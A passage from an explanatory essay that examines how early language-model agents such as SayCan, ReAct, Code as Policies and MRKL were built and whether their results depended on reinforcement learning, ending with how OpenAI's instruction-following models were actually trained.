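| Cloned policy, given the whole instruction | – | 0% |
| Cloned policy, given the nearest known command | – | 9% |

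Removing the affordances lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points, or about 17 instructions. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that grounding the language model in this way "nearly doubles the performance". Grounding raises the success rate by a quarter, though it does roughly halve the errors.

The largest difference was on 11 "embodiment" instructions, which test whether the plan suits the robot's current situation. Affordances raised the number of correct plans from two (18%) to seven (64%). For example, the robot might be asked to put a coke can on the far counter when it is already standing there holding the can. The right plan is to put the can down. A language model without a camera can't detect the robot's situation, and the usual order of steps in its prompt begins with finding the can. On the 15 instructions that spelled out the steps, affordances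 made no difference (93% either way), and on the 15 longest tasks they added one correct plan.

The 17 points measure what affordances of all kinds added, not just those learned through RL, because the version without affordances also lacked the distance formula, the constants and the rule about completed skills. For the robot with the can already in its hand, that last rule may matter more than anything learned through RL. Ahn and colleagues also show a case in which someone asks for two sodas and the affordances stop the plan from ending after the first. The competing options at that point were presumably "done", with its constant of 0.1, and finding the second can, with an affordance based on distance. If so, RL played no part in keeping the plan going. None of the paper's comparisons removes only the learned picking values, so RL's share of the 17 points could be anything from small to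 most of them.

I read the paper's argument as more favorable to RL than the test is. Ahn and colleagues call the value functions "crucial" for translating what the robot can control into an understanding of the scene. They also say they deliberately mixed learned and hand-set affordances to show that the method accepts both. Although this mix makes the robot more flexible, it makes the experiment less informative.

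Changing the language model had an effect of similar size. The April 2022 version of SayCan used FLAN, an older Google model with 137 billion weights that was trained on instructions with supervised learning. Google announced a switch to PaLM that August, in a statement quoted in the Alignment Forum post *Google AI integrates PaLM with robotics SayCan update*. Correct plans rose from 70% to 84% and completed tasks from 61% to 74%, with no new training for the robot. But both versions scored 64% on the embodiment instructions. Ahn and colleagues trace most of those failures to wrong affordances, which a better language model can't correct. Over all instructions, they attribute 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances.

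Affordances seem to matter more when the language model is weaker. When FLAN wrote its plans freely and the program matched each step to the nearest skill, only 43% of the plans were correct, and none of those for embodiment or long tasks were. The full method raised FLAN to 70%, a gain of 27 points, compared with 10 for PaLM. Part of FLAN's gain must come from scoring a fixed list of skills instead of generating text, which may have suited FLAN better.

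The remaining losses occur between the plan and the finished task, when cloned and conventional controllers move the robot. In the real kitchen, 93% of the plans for the spelled-out instructions were correct, but the robot completed only 47% of the tasks. In the separate drawer test, every plan was correct, but only a third of the attempts succeeded. None of the controllers responsible for these failures was trained with RL. The last two rows of the table show that imitation could not have done the job without a language model either. A cloned policy that can pick up a sponge cannot determine how to respond to a spilled drink.

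### The tabletop version without an RL-trained value function

Google also released a small version of SayCan in which a simulated arm moves colored blocks into bowls, onto other blocks or to marked positions on a table. It uses the same selection rule but has no value function trained by RL. The web page *use knowledge and ground truth to improve reliability of LMM generated contents* reproduces the code, so readers can check every part.

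The language model is text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had already trained further to follow instructions. It scores 53 options, which are the 52 ways to move one of four blocks to one of 13 destinations, plus "done". The affordances come from ViLD, which detects objects that match a text description. A move gets an affordance of 1 if ViLD has found both the block and its destination, and 0 otherwise. The corners and the middle of the table always count as found, and "done" gets 0.2. For each move, a network uses the image and the command to predict where to grasp and where to let go. It learned this by behavior cloning from about 10,000 demonstrations, which a short program generated using the blocks' true positions from the simulator.

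The tabletop version therefore has a learned policy and a learned veto on the language model's choices, but neither was trained with RL. The selection rule accepts any number between 0 and 1, however it was produced. SayCan used RL for the kitchen robot but not in the tabletop code, which is the version most people could run.

The detector is a cruder guide than a value function could be. It shows that a block is on the table, whereas a value function can in principle also reflect that an object is out of reach or at an awkward angle. In this code, the detector runs once, before planning begins, and the arm doesn't move until the plan is complete, so the affordances stay the same while the blocks change places. The kitchen robot observes the scene again before every step. Ahn and colleagues report no success rates for the tabletop version, so it shows that the design can run without RL but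 not what the robot would lose. The same code includes an alternative with no affordances, which lists the detected objects in the prompt. According to a comment beside it, this is generally sufficient for such a simple scene.

### Inner Monologue and Code as Policies

Later in 2022, two more Google projects put information about the world into text or code and relied less on value functions. SayCan could not detect when a skill had failed. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by adding reports to the prompt, for instance that a grasp had failed or which objects were visible. All three versions of the system used frozen language models. Like SayCan, the kitchen version used PaLM, cloned policies for the learned manipulation skills, and value functions from RL. It also had a success detector, which was CLIP, a model that matches images with text, fine-tuned on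 labeled robot episodes. The simulated tabletop version combined a small InstructGPT model with a policy cloned from 20,000 demonstrations. The real tabletop version used the same language model with a ready-made object detector and scripted movements, and needed no further training. In 120 kitchen trials, some of which people deliberately disrupted, SayCan completed 31% of the tasks. With no additional RL, adding the success detector raised this to 49%, and adding a person's list of visible objects raised it to 60%.

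*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) dropped SayCan's fixed list of skills. Liang and colleagues prompted OpenAI's code-writing model code-davinci-002 with example commands and matching Python programs, and the robot ran whatever program the model wrote for a new command. Such a program can use a loop to move a block five centimeters at a time until it has passed a bowl, which SayCan could do only if someone had first built a skill for it. The tabletop robot used a ready-made object detector and a scripted pick-and-place routine, so the project trained nothing. In simulation, Liang and colleagues compared the method with a policy cloned from 30,000 demonstrations. The cloned policy did better on familiar tasks that called for precise spatial arrangement, with 97% success against 89%. It never succeeded on unfamiliar multi-step tasks, while the generated programs succeeded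 80% of the time. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) credits the project with crystallizing the approach of treating a generated program as the robot's policy.

Code as Policies involved less training than SayCan but placed looser limits on what the language model could make the robot do. SayCan's model can only rank prebuilt skills, and a value function or a formula can rule out its choice. In Code as Policies, the model writes the control logic itself. Before running a program, the system checks that it contains no import statements, no special variables beginning with two underscores and no calls to the Python functions that execute further code. These checks restrict the program's access to the computer, but they don't test whether the resulting movement is feasible or sensible. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes every instruction is feasible, and that they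 cannot tell in advance whether a response will be correct.

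## ReAct and MRKL: prompts written by hand and prompts learned by gradient

Code as Policies needed no training because its prompt showed the model what to write. ReAct works the same way, and it is probably the system people most often mean when they say a language model can act without RL. Yao and colleagues compared their prompts with agents trained by imitation and by RL, and found that the prompts performed better. People often describe MRKL the same way, but AI21 Labs trained part of it by gradient descent.

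### Thoughts as actions

An acting system normally chooses from a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, such as searches or clicks. Yao and colleagues enlarge this set to

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language, so that writing any piece of text also counts as an action. They call such a text a thought. A thought changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation. It only joins the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, where it can influence what the model writes next.

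One example in their prompts asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. The first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area and then find its elevation. The first action searches Wikipedia for the orogeny. The opening of the article doesn't mention the eastern sector, so the next action looks for that phrase on the page and finds that the sector extends into the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" turns up two regions, so the next search is for the one in the United States. Its article gives a range of about 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the last action submits that as the answer.

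A person wrote this sequence, except for the Wikipedia text. Given six such examples and a new question, the model continues the pattern, and the program runs each action and pastes in the observation. The model can use only three commands. One returns the first five sentences of an article (or similar titles if the article doesn't exist), one finds the next sentence containing a given phrase, and one submits the answer. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept the search tool weak to force the model to reason its way to the right page.

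The main experiments used a frozen PaLM-540B, the model that planned for SayCan's kitchen robot. Each prompt contained one to six examples. PaLM had no instruction tuning, which Yao and colleagues suggest may be why text-davinci-002 did better in a side experiment. No reward model ranked the outputs, and no other part of the system learned anything. ReAct's main results therefore meet the description "no RL on the language model" at least as strictly as those of the other three systems.

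### ReAct against trained agents

Two of the benchmarks involve long sequences of actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with tasks such as finding a pan, cleaning it and putting it away. WebShop is a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy an item that matches an instruction. The table shows the share of tasks that each method completed.

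| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, best prompt | 71% | 40.0% |
| ReAct, average of six prompts | 57% | – |
| Same examples without thoughts ("Act") | 45% (best prompt) | 30.1% |
| Imitation | 37% (best of eight) | 29.1% |
| Imitation followed by RL | – | 28.7% |
| Human experts | – | 59.6% |

BUTLER, the ALFWorld imitation agent, learned from 100,000 expert trajectories for each of the six task types. For ReAct, Yao and colleagues annotated only three per type, or 18 in all. Each prompt contained two of the three, so the different pairs and orderings gave six prompts per type.

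The 71% is the score of the best prompt, picked by its results on the same 134 games that the table reports, so the average of 57% is a better estimate of how a new prompt would score. The worst prompt scored 48%, so rearranging the same three examples changed the result by as much as 23 points, though even the worst prompt beat BUTLER's best result.

Yao and colleagues summarize these results by saying that ReAct "outperforms imitation and reinforcement learning methods", but only the WebShop comparison includes RL. There the imitation agent learned from 1,012 human trajectories, and the RL agent was then trained with RL on another 10,587 instructions. RL raised the average score, which gives partial credit for each desired attribute, from 59.9 to 62.4. The success rate changed by only 0.4 points, or two tasks out of 500. The prompt without thoughts already matched both trained agents, so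 ReAct's lead of about ten points in success rate came from adding thoughts.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia articles, acting didn't help by itself. ReAct answered 27.4% of the questions correctly. PaLM answered 29.4% correctly when it reasoned step by step from memory and 25.7% when it searched without writing thoughts. Yao and colleagues read 200 of the outputs to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when PaLM worked from memory and for none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, often by repeating the same thought and action in a loop, and 23% of its failures followed a search that returned nothing useful.

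Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. If ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the program had PaLM reason from memory 21 times and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy to 35.1%. Like WebGPT's best-of-64, this chooses among many outputs at run time, but it counts votes instead of using a learned reward. Models trained specifically for the task still did far better, at 67.5%.

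### What a fair test of RL would need

ReAct's better results than the trained agents don't measure the effect of RL, because too much else differed. PaLM has 540 billion weights and was trained on an enormous amount of text, including plenty about where people keep household objects. The trained agents were much smaller networks of other designs, and they did not write thoughts. If PaLM had been trained with the same imitation and RL, it might have beaten ReAct easily, or it might not have, but nobody ran that experiment in 2022.

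A footnote in the ReAct paper shows how much the choice of network matters. Other researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3, on 3,553 ALFWorld tasks, and it did much better than BUTLER with a tiny fraction of the data. Yao and colleagues left it out of the comparison because it had trained on all the task types together, while the other agents handled each type separately. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the table includes no fine-tuned language model on ALFWorld.

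Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) later made the missing comparison in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. They took open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and either prompted them or trained them with RL. With ReAct prompting, the version with 7 billion weights completed 31.2% of the ALFWorld tasks and 19.5% of the WebShop tasks. PPO raised these figures to 80.4% and 68.7%, and their own RL method reached 90.8% and 72.8%. Their method has the model attempt each task eight times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the rest. It also compares different actions taken from the same situation, such as two clicks on one page of search results.

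For comparison, Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.3% and 35.9% with prompting alone. With the model held fixed, RL made a very large difference on the two benchmarks where ReAct had beaten trained agents. The RL-trained models still use the ReAct format, writing out their reasoning before each action.

This test also has gaps. Feng and colleagues did not train any version of Qwen by imitation, so their results show what RL adds to prompting but not what it adds to other kinds of training. The RL models also practiced extensively on tasks of the same kind as the test, while the prompted ones had only their prompts. Later papers add less support than they seem to, because they measure the gain from RL again but appear to reuse a single measurement of ReAct. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 90.1% on ALFWorld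 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights after RL, compared with 12.8% for ReAct prompting. But the 12.8% comes from earlier reports and matches the figure Feng and colleagues published. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) gives the same 12.8%.

Prompting seems to need a capable model. When *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) repeated the ALFWorld experiment with eight small open models, the best completed 40% of the tasks. On HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues found that ReAct was the worst of their four prompting methods for versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion weights. It was surprising that a very large frozen model could beat small trained ones in 2022, but this is evidence about pretraining and scale at least as much as about RL.

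### Do the thoughts do the work?

Researchers have also disputed why ReAct worked. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argued that its success in ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test tasks, and owed little to the thoughts. Each ALFWorld prompt contains two solved tasks of the same type as the new one. If the task is to put a soap bottle on the toilet, an example might show how to put a spray bottle there.

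The authors tested this by altering the examples. An expanded version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added more models and a condition without thoughts. PaLM was no longer available, so they used newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows the share of ALFWorld tasks completed.

| Model | ReAct | No thoughts | Placebo thoughts | All thoughts at the start | Both examples from another task type |
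|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 34.3% | 30% | 46.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 50.7% | 44% | 41% | 61.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 23.3% | – | 36.6% | 43.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26.7% | 70% | 36.6% | 40% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 43.3% | 30% | 50% | 6.6% |

The last column is the strongest evidence. All the task types share the same household and mostly the same actions, so a person who had seen how to heat an apple could work out how to put one on a shelf, but the models almost never could. GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 52% to 9% even when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task involved two. Replacing the names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo from 27.6% to 1.6%, although GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude lost only a few points.

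The evidence about thoughts is more mixed than Bhambri and colleagues suggest. Replacing the reasoning in the examples with a placebo thought, an empty phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step, helped both versions of GPT-4. But it cut Claude's success rate almost in half and also hurt GPT-3.5 Instruct, and those two models had done best with ReAct. Claude and GPT-4 attempted only 60 tasks each, so a difference of a few points means little, but Claude's drop amounts to 16 tasks. Moving all the thoughts to the start helped every OpenAI model, which counts against the claim that thoughts need to alternate with actions. This doesn't show that thoughts are useless, because the model still reads and writes them.

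Some of the failures probably have more to do with the surrounding program than with reasoning. GPT-4o scored zero in ALFWorld under every condition because it added explanations to its commands that the program couldn't parse. The same model completed 48% of the tasks in Feng and colleagues' setup. On WebShop, no model in the critique got above 8%, compared with PaLM's 40%. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that choosing test instructions at random may have removed a resemblance between the examples and the tests. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the original experiment, which used a single example for all 500 instructions.

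Yao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their original experiments contain a partial answer. The prompts with and without thoughts used the same trajectories, so they resembled the test tasks equally. On PaLM, the thoughts still improved ALFWorld results by 62% on average, with a gain for each of the six prompts. Prompts whose thoughts only restated the current goal and subgoal reached 53% at best, compared with 71% for the full version. In another demonstration, a person made a failing run succeed by deleting one false sentence from a thought and adding hints to another. So the thoughts probably did matter for PaLM, but they matter much less for some later models, or even make their results worse.

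Both findings can be true: the examples supply the pattern for a type of task, and the thoughts help some models follow it. The critique is a useful reminder that ReAct relied on demonstrations, although it put them into the prompt, whereas behavior cloning trains them into the weights. The critique gives no reason to think that ReAct used RL, but it does weaken the idea that the frozen model could already act and needed only an instruction. The need for hand-made examples is somewhat less severe than the last column implies. When Bhambri and colleagues used one prompt with six examples, one for each task type, the models that could fit it into their input did about as well as before.

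### The ReAct models that did learn

ReAct also has a trained version. Writing out thoughts and actions by hand is slow, so Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 ReAct trajectories that had ended in a correct answer and used them to fine-tune the versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion weights. In this supervised training, these smaller models learned to reproduce the entire trajectory of thoughts, actions and observations for a given question.

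Fine-tuning took ReAct from the worst of the four methods at these sizes to the best on HotpotQA. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B. Models fine-tuned to answer directly, or to reason from memory, did significantly worse. Yao and colleagues think those models were mostly memorizing facts, some of them false, while the ReAct models were learning how to look things up. The training schedule fits this explanation. The ReAct models kept improving over 4,000 steps of 64 examples each, about 85 passes through the data, whereas the others soon began to get worse.

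The filter checked only the final answer. In the sample that Yao and colleagues read by hand, 6% of ReAct's correct answers relied on invented facts or reasoning. At that rate, about 180 of the 3,000 examples used to train the smaller models would have contained such errors. Keeping only successful examples works somewhat like a reward, as it did for SayCan's robot episodes. Whether that makes the training a form of RL depends on details such as whether the model being trained produced those examples itself.

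Yao and colleagues thought that fine-tuning on more human-written data might realize ReAct's potential better than prompting, and noted that complex tasks can require more demonstrations than fit into a prompt. They also wrote that combining ReAct with RL and training on many tasks "could result in stronger agents". The results from Feng and colleagues support this.

### Jurassic-X and its learned prompt

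MRKL (pronounced "miracle", and short for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language) is a general design that AI21 Labs used to build a system called Jurassic-X. A MRKL system's modules can include calculators, databases and neural networks, and an input that fits none of them goes to a general-purpose language model. A module's answer can go straight to the user or to another module, so the system doesn't need a loop like ReAct's.

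MRKL's router is trained, so "just prompting" is the wrong description of the system. Karpas and colleagues call the router "a specialized neural net" and write that connecting a language model to a calculator requires training the router to extract the right inputs. They leave how it chooses a module for a separate discussion. They describe the next step in detail: the router has to turn a question such as "How much is twenty seven plus thirteen?" into numbers and an operation that a calculator can use.

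For this they used J1-Large, their own language model with 7 billion weights, and a soft prompt of 10 tokens. A language model first looks up each token in a table that gives a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and the rest of the network works with these vectors. A written prompt is made of actual tokens, so it can only use vectors from the table. A soft prompt consists of vectors $p_1, \ldots, p_{10}$ that can take any values, placed in front of the vectors for the question.

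Gradient descent finds good values. If $x$ is a question and $y$ the correct input for the calculator, the usual training loss is

$$L(p_1, \ldots, p_{10}) = -\sum_j \log p_\theta\big(y_j \mid p_1, \ldots, p_{10}, x, y_{<j}\big)$$

The loss is the same as in behavior cloning, but training changes only the ten vectors and keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed. If each vector had 4,000 numbers, training would adjust 40,000 numbers instead of 7 billion. The learned vectors usually don't correspond to any readable text, so nobody could have written them by hand.

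Karpas and colleagues wanted to keep the model frozen because a model fine-tuned for one task loses some of its versatility. Training one model on many tasks avoids this at first, but adding another task later means retraining on all of them. A soft prompt can serve one module without affecting the others. The training examples came from templates that a program filled with numbers, so this part of Jurassic-X needed neither human demonstrations nor a reward.

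The first experiment varied the length of the numbers. Training used only 40 single-digit addition problems, and the test went up to nine digits. Accuracy on addition was 100% at every length. On multiplication it was 98% for six-digit numbers and 100% for the rest. GPT-3, which had to do the addition itself, scored 80% with three digits, 26% with four and 9% with five. These results show the value of a calculator more than that of training, since the router only had to copy the digits correctly. An ordinary prompt with ten worked examples also scored 100% at every length.

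The soft prompt was more accurate than the ordinary prompt when the numbers were written as words. After training on such examples, its accuracy stayed at 95% or above for additions with up to nine digits. The ordinary prompt's accuracy was 93% with three digits, 38% with six and 0% with nine. The soft prompt was also less sensitive to changes in phrasing. Both methods used only examples of the form "How much is 5 plus 3?" and were then tested on other wordings. The ordinary prompt dropped to 78% on "What is the sum of 5 and 3?" and to 22% on the unfinished statement "The sum of 5 and 3 is", while the soft prompt stayed above 99% on both.

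Learned prompts can be brittle too. A soft prompt trained on numbers written as digits got 15.6% right when the test used words, while one trained on words scored 98.7% on digits. Training on single operations carried over to many problems with two, but accuracy was 1% for sums that contained a product, such as "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?" As with ReAct's examples, success depended on how closely the training problems resembled the test. A developer who knows about a gap can fill it by generating more examples. Gradient descent can use thousands of them, while a written prompt has room for far fewer.

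AI21 used supervised learning to fit the soft prompt, and Karpas and colleagues describe no RL anywhere in Jurassic-X.

### The other MRKL

Many developers met the name MRKL in LangChain, an open-source library for building programs around language models. It included a class called ZeroShotAgent, described in its code as an "Agent for the MRKL chain". The agent's type in the same code is ZERO_SHOT_REACT_DESCRIPTION, so it carries the names of both systems, but its design is much closer to ReAct.

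LangChain's default prompt lists the available tools and asks the model to answer in a fixed format of thought, action, action input and observation, repeated as often as necessary. A few lines of code search the model's text for the labels "Action:" and "Action Input:" to find which tool to run. The chain has no trained router or soft prompt. The example in the LangChain documentation builds it from only an off-the-shelf OpenAI model, a written prompt and a set of tools.

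This agent also uses less guidance than ReAct did. Its default prompt describes the tools and the format but contains no worked examples, which is what "zero-shot" normally means. In *langchain agents*, a tutorial by the database company Pinecone, the agent works out (4.5*2.1)^2.2. The model writes that it needs to calculate the expression, names the calculator and copies the expression into the input line, and the program returns 139.94. Jurassic-X had a trained soft prompt for writing the calculator's input. The tutorial's example is an easy case, though, because the expression is already in symbols. It doesn't test the number words and unusual phrasings that AI21's ordinary prompt failed on.

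The MRKL name has since faded from LangChain. The developers mark the ZeroShotAgent class as deprecated on its JavaScript reference page, *agents.ZeroShotAgent*, and recommend the createReactAgent function. Someone who knows MRKL only through LangChain could reasonably conclude that it was just prompting, because LangChain's version was. All the learning in that version happened in whatever training OpenAI had given the model before the developer wrote any code.

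## What training the instruction-following models had already had

A frozen model can carry the effects of RL done before the system's builders started using it. Suppose a company trains a model with PPO and sells access to it. A developer who gives this model a ReAct prompt changes no weights and computes no reward, and can truthfully report that the project involved no RL. But the PPO run has already shifted the probabilities of the tokens the agent writes, including the commands the developer's program executes.

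Whether the acting systems of 2022 used a language model already trained with RL depends on a handful of checkpoints. PaLM wasn't available outside Google, so many people who wanted to build an acting system used OpenAI's API, which takes text from a program and returns a model's continuation. The obvious choice there was a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. For nearly all of 2022, these models had not gone through RLHF, at least in the narrow sense of RL against a reward model. Many people believed they had, because the InstructGPT paper describes RLHF at length.

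### The recipe in the InstructGPT paper

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and worked mostly with prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Training had three stages.

1. *Demonstrations.* Contractors wrote good responses, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce them by supervised training on about 13,000 prompts. The model went through this data 16 times. Its loss on held-out demonstrations started to get worse after the first pass, but reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving, so Ouyang and colleagues carried on and used the reward model to select the final version, as OpenAI had done with WebGPT.

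2. *Reward model.* For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. Ranking $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a single ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and a reward model that met them in shuffled order overfitted within a single pass. Training therefore processed all the pairs for a prompt together. The reward model had 6 billion weights even when the policy had 175 billion, because training larger ones could be unstable.

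3. *PPO.* The model from the first stage answered about 31,000 customer prompts that had no human labels, and PPO trained it against the reward model, with a KL penalty as in WebGPT.

RL made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To limit the damage, Ouyang and colleagues added another term to the quantity that training maximizes:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

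Here $x$ is a piece of ordinary pretraining text, $\pi_\phi$ is the policy and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the term. This term is the pretraining objective again, mixed into the RL so that the model doesn't get worse at predicting ordinary text. In the paper, "InstructGPT" usually means the models trained with this mixture.

About 73% of the time, contractors preferred responses from the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT, which had gone through the RL stage, to those from the model trained on demonstrations alone. But none of the three stages involved browsing, tools or robots, so an agent built on such a model would inherit RL training for giving responses that people like, not for carrying out tasks.

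### The models that customers could use

In January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that the InstructGPT models had become the default on its API. The announcement describes RLHF as the core technique, with the same three stages. OpenAI estimated that the procedure used less than 2% as much computation and data as pretraining, and suggested that it mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. But OpenAI noted in a footnote that the deployed models were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method" that it would describe in a later publication.

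The announcement is accurate if you include its footnote. Most readers probably didn't read the footnote, and the main text gave them no reason to suspect that the model they could rent differed from the one in the paper.

OpenAI explained the training method late in 2022, in an index of models for researchers. The page is gone, but an archived copy survives. OpenAI called the method FeedME and described it as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It listed four models under FeedME: text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002, and the smaller text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001. It listed PPO as the method for text-davinci-003.

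In its simplest form, FeedME minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{demo}}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\! \sum_{(x,y)\,:\,s(x,y)=7} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $D_{\text{demo}}$ the set of human demonstrations and $s$ the rating that a labeler gave to a model's sample. (OpenAI's short description doesn't cover details such as how much weight each source of examples got.) Both sums have the form of behavior cloning. A sample with a rating of 6 drops out and has no effect on the weights, whereas PPO would actively lower the probability of a response that scored below expectations. FeedME also needs no reward model, since people rate the samples directly. Whether training on a model's best-rated samples is nevertheless a kind of RL is a separate question, which the next section takes up.

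The table puts the OpenAI checkpoints beside the other models that the acting systems used.

| Checkpoint | On public offer from | Training | Acting systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | 2020 | Pretraining | WebGPT started from the same GPT-3 family |
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 | Pretraining, then demonstrations | – |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | Pretraining, then FeedME | – |
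| code-davinci-002 | March 2022 | Pretraining on text and code | Code as Policies |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | As code-davinci-002, then FeedME | ReAct (side experiment), tabletop SayCan |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | Same base model; PPO | – |
| PaLM, 540 billion weights | Not in 2022 | Pretraining | SayCan, ReAct |
| FLAN, 137 billion weights | Not in 2022 | Pretraining, then supervised instruction tuning | First version of SayCan |
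| J1-Large (Jurassic-1 family) | August 2021 | Pretraining | Jurassic-X |

Two of these rows are partly inferred. OpenAI dates its first deployed instruction-following model to January 2021, and Ouyang and colleagues mention that the early API versions were trained only on demonstrations. Both details fit davinci-instruct-beta, the first such model on the API. The January 2022 announcement doesn't name a checkpoint either, but text-davinci-001 is the only plausible candidate. OpenAI released its successor, text-davinci-002, alongside code-davinci-002 and new editing features, on 15 March 2022 according to the forum thread *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*.

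OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, going by the date of a post by its alignment researcher Jan Leike in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* calls it a "true" RLHF model, in contrast to text-davinci-002. The Decoder reported that Leike described text-davinci-003 as largely equivalent, though not identical, to the InstructGPT models. There is no sign that OpenAI offered the public an earlier PPO-trained language model. If it did not, a close relative of the paper's InstructGPT first reached paying customers ten months after OpenAI announced InstructGPT as the default. By then all four of the main acting systems had been public for weeks or months.

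The shared name makes other papers hard to interpret. Inner Monologue, for instance, used a small model that it calls InstructGPT for its tabletop robots. Google's researchers presumably used the model through the public API. If so, it was probably one of the smaller FeedME models, even though the citation is to a paper about PPO.

The term "instruction-tuned" is no more precise. FLAN was trained on existing academic datasets, such as those for classification and question answering, with an instruction attached to each task. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's data. The resulting model did about as well as an ordinary GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and their contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to its responses 78% of the time. They suggest that the academic data had the wrong mix of tasks, since classification and question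 answering made up about 18% of what API customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

### ReAct on text-davinci-002

In an appendix to the ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues repeated two of their PaLM experiments with text-davinci-002. On a random sample of 500 HotpotQA questions, text-davinci-002 answered 30.8% correctly and PaLM 29.4%. On ALFWorld, text-davinci-002 completed 78.4% of the tasks and PaLM 70.9%. Yao and colleagues write that text-davinci-002 did better "possibly because" it had been fine-tuned to follow human instructions.

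The HotpotQA gap is seven questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. The ALFWorld gap is ten games out of 134 and somewhat more convincing, particularly since both models used the prompt that had worked best for PaLM. But besides instruction tuning, the two models differ in developer, size and pretraining data, and text-davinci-002 had the extra pretraining on code, which may help a model stick to a rigid command format. Running the same prompts on code-davinci-002 would have come much closer to isolating the effect of FeedME. SayCan's results, if anything, point the other way, because the robot planned better with PaLM than with the instruction-tuned FLAN, although FLAN was also a much smaller model. Yao and colleagues' explanation is reasonable, and they were right to hedge it.

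Their name for the model, "GPT-3", leaves out all this history. The paper they cite for it, by Brown and colleagues in 2020, describes a model with neither instruction tuning nor the later pretraining. OpenAI used the same name at the time, having introduced text-davinci-002 as the latest version of GPT-3. The name GPT-3.5, for the newer family built on code-davinci-002, became public only with the model index.

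The choice of checkpoint mattered more than it normally would in a side experiment, because the code Yao and colleagues released was for these GPT-3 runs. Anyone outside Google who wanted to reproduce ReAct in October 2022 would naturally have started with text-davinci-002.

ReAct, the tabletop SayCan and Code as Policies did not run on models trained with RLHF in the narrow sense, and for ReAct this was true of both PaLM and text-davinci-002. The claim people sometimes make, that the first language-model agents worked because they ran on RLHF models, is therefore wrong for these systems. From the end of November 2022, a developer could switch such an agent to a PPO-trained model by changing one digit in the model's name, while keeping the same prompt, tools and loop.

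### "Mode collapse due to RLHF"

The best-documented case of the mistake involves random numbers and chatbot clichés rather than agents. In November 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus, who did the work at the AI safety company Conjecture, published a collection of odd behaviors in text-davinci-002 under the title "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", since shortened to *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Mode collapse here means a strong bias toward particular completions, even where many others would be reasonable.

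When asked "Are bugs real?", for example, the original davinci gave varied replies. Nearly every sample from text-davinci-002 said that there was no one answer, and the model often gave the next token a probability above 99%. Even after someone rewrote the middle of a reply, the continuation usually returned to the same ending, that it is up to each individual to decide. The post calls such endings attractors.

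Random numbers allow a cleaner test. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Depending on the wording, text-davinci-002 put between roughly 10% and 70% on a single favorite, often 97. Entropy measures the difference:

$$H = -\sum_w p(w) \ln p(w)$$

An even choice among 101 numbers has an entropy of $\ln 101$, or about 4.6 nats. If one number is chosen 70% of the time and the other hundred are equally likely, the entropy is about 2.0 nats.

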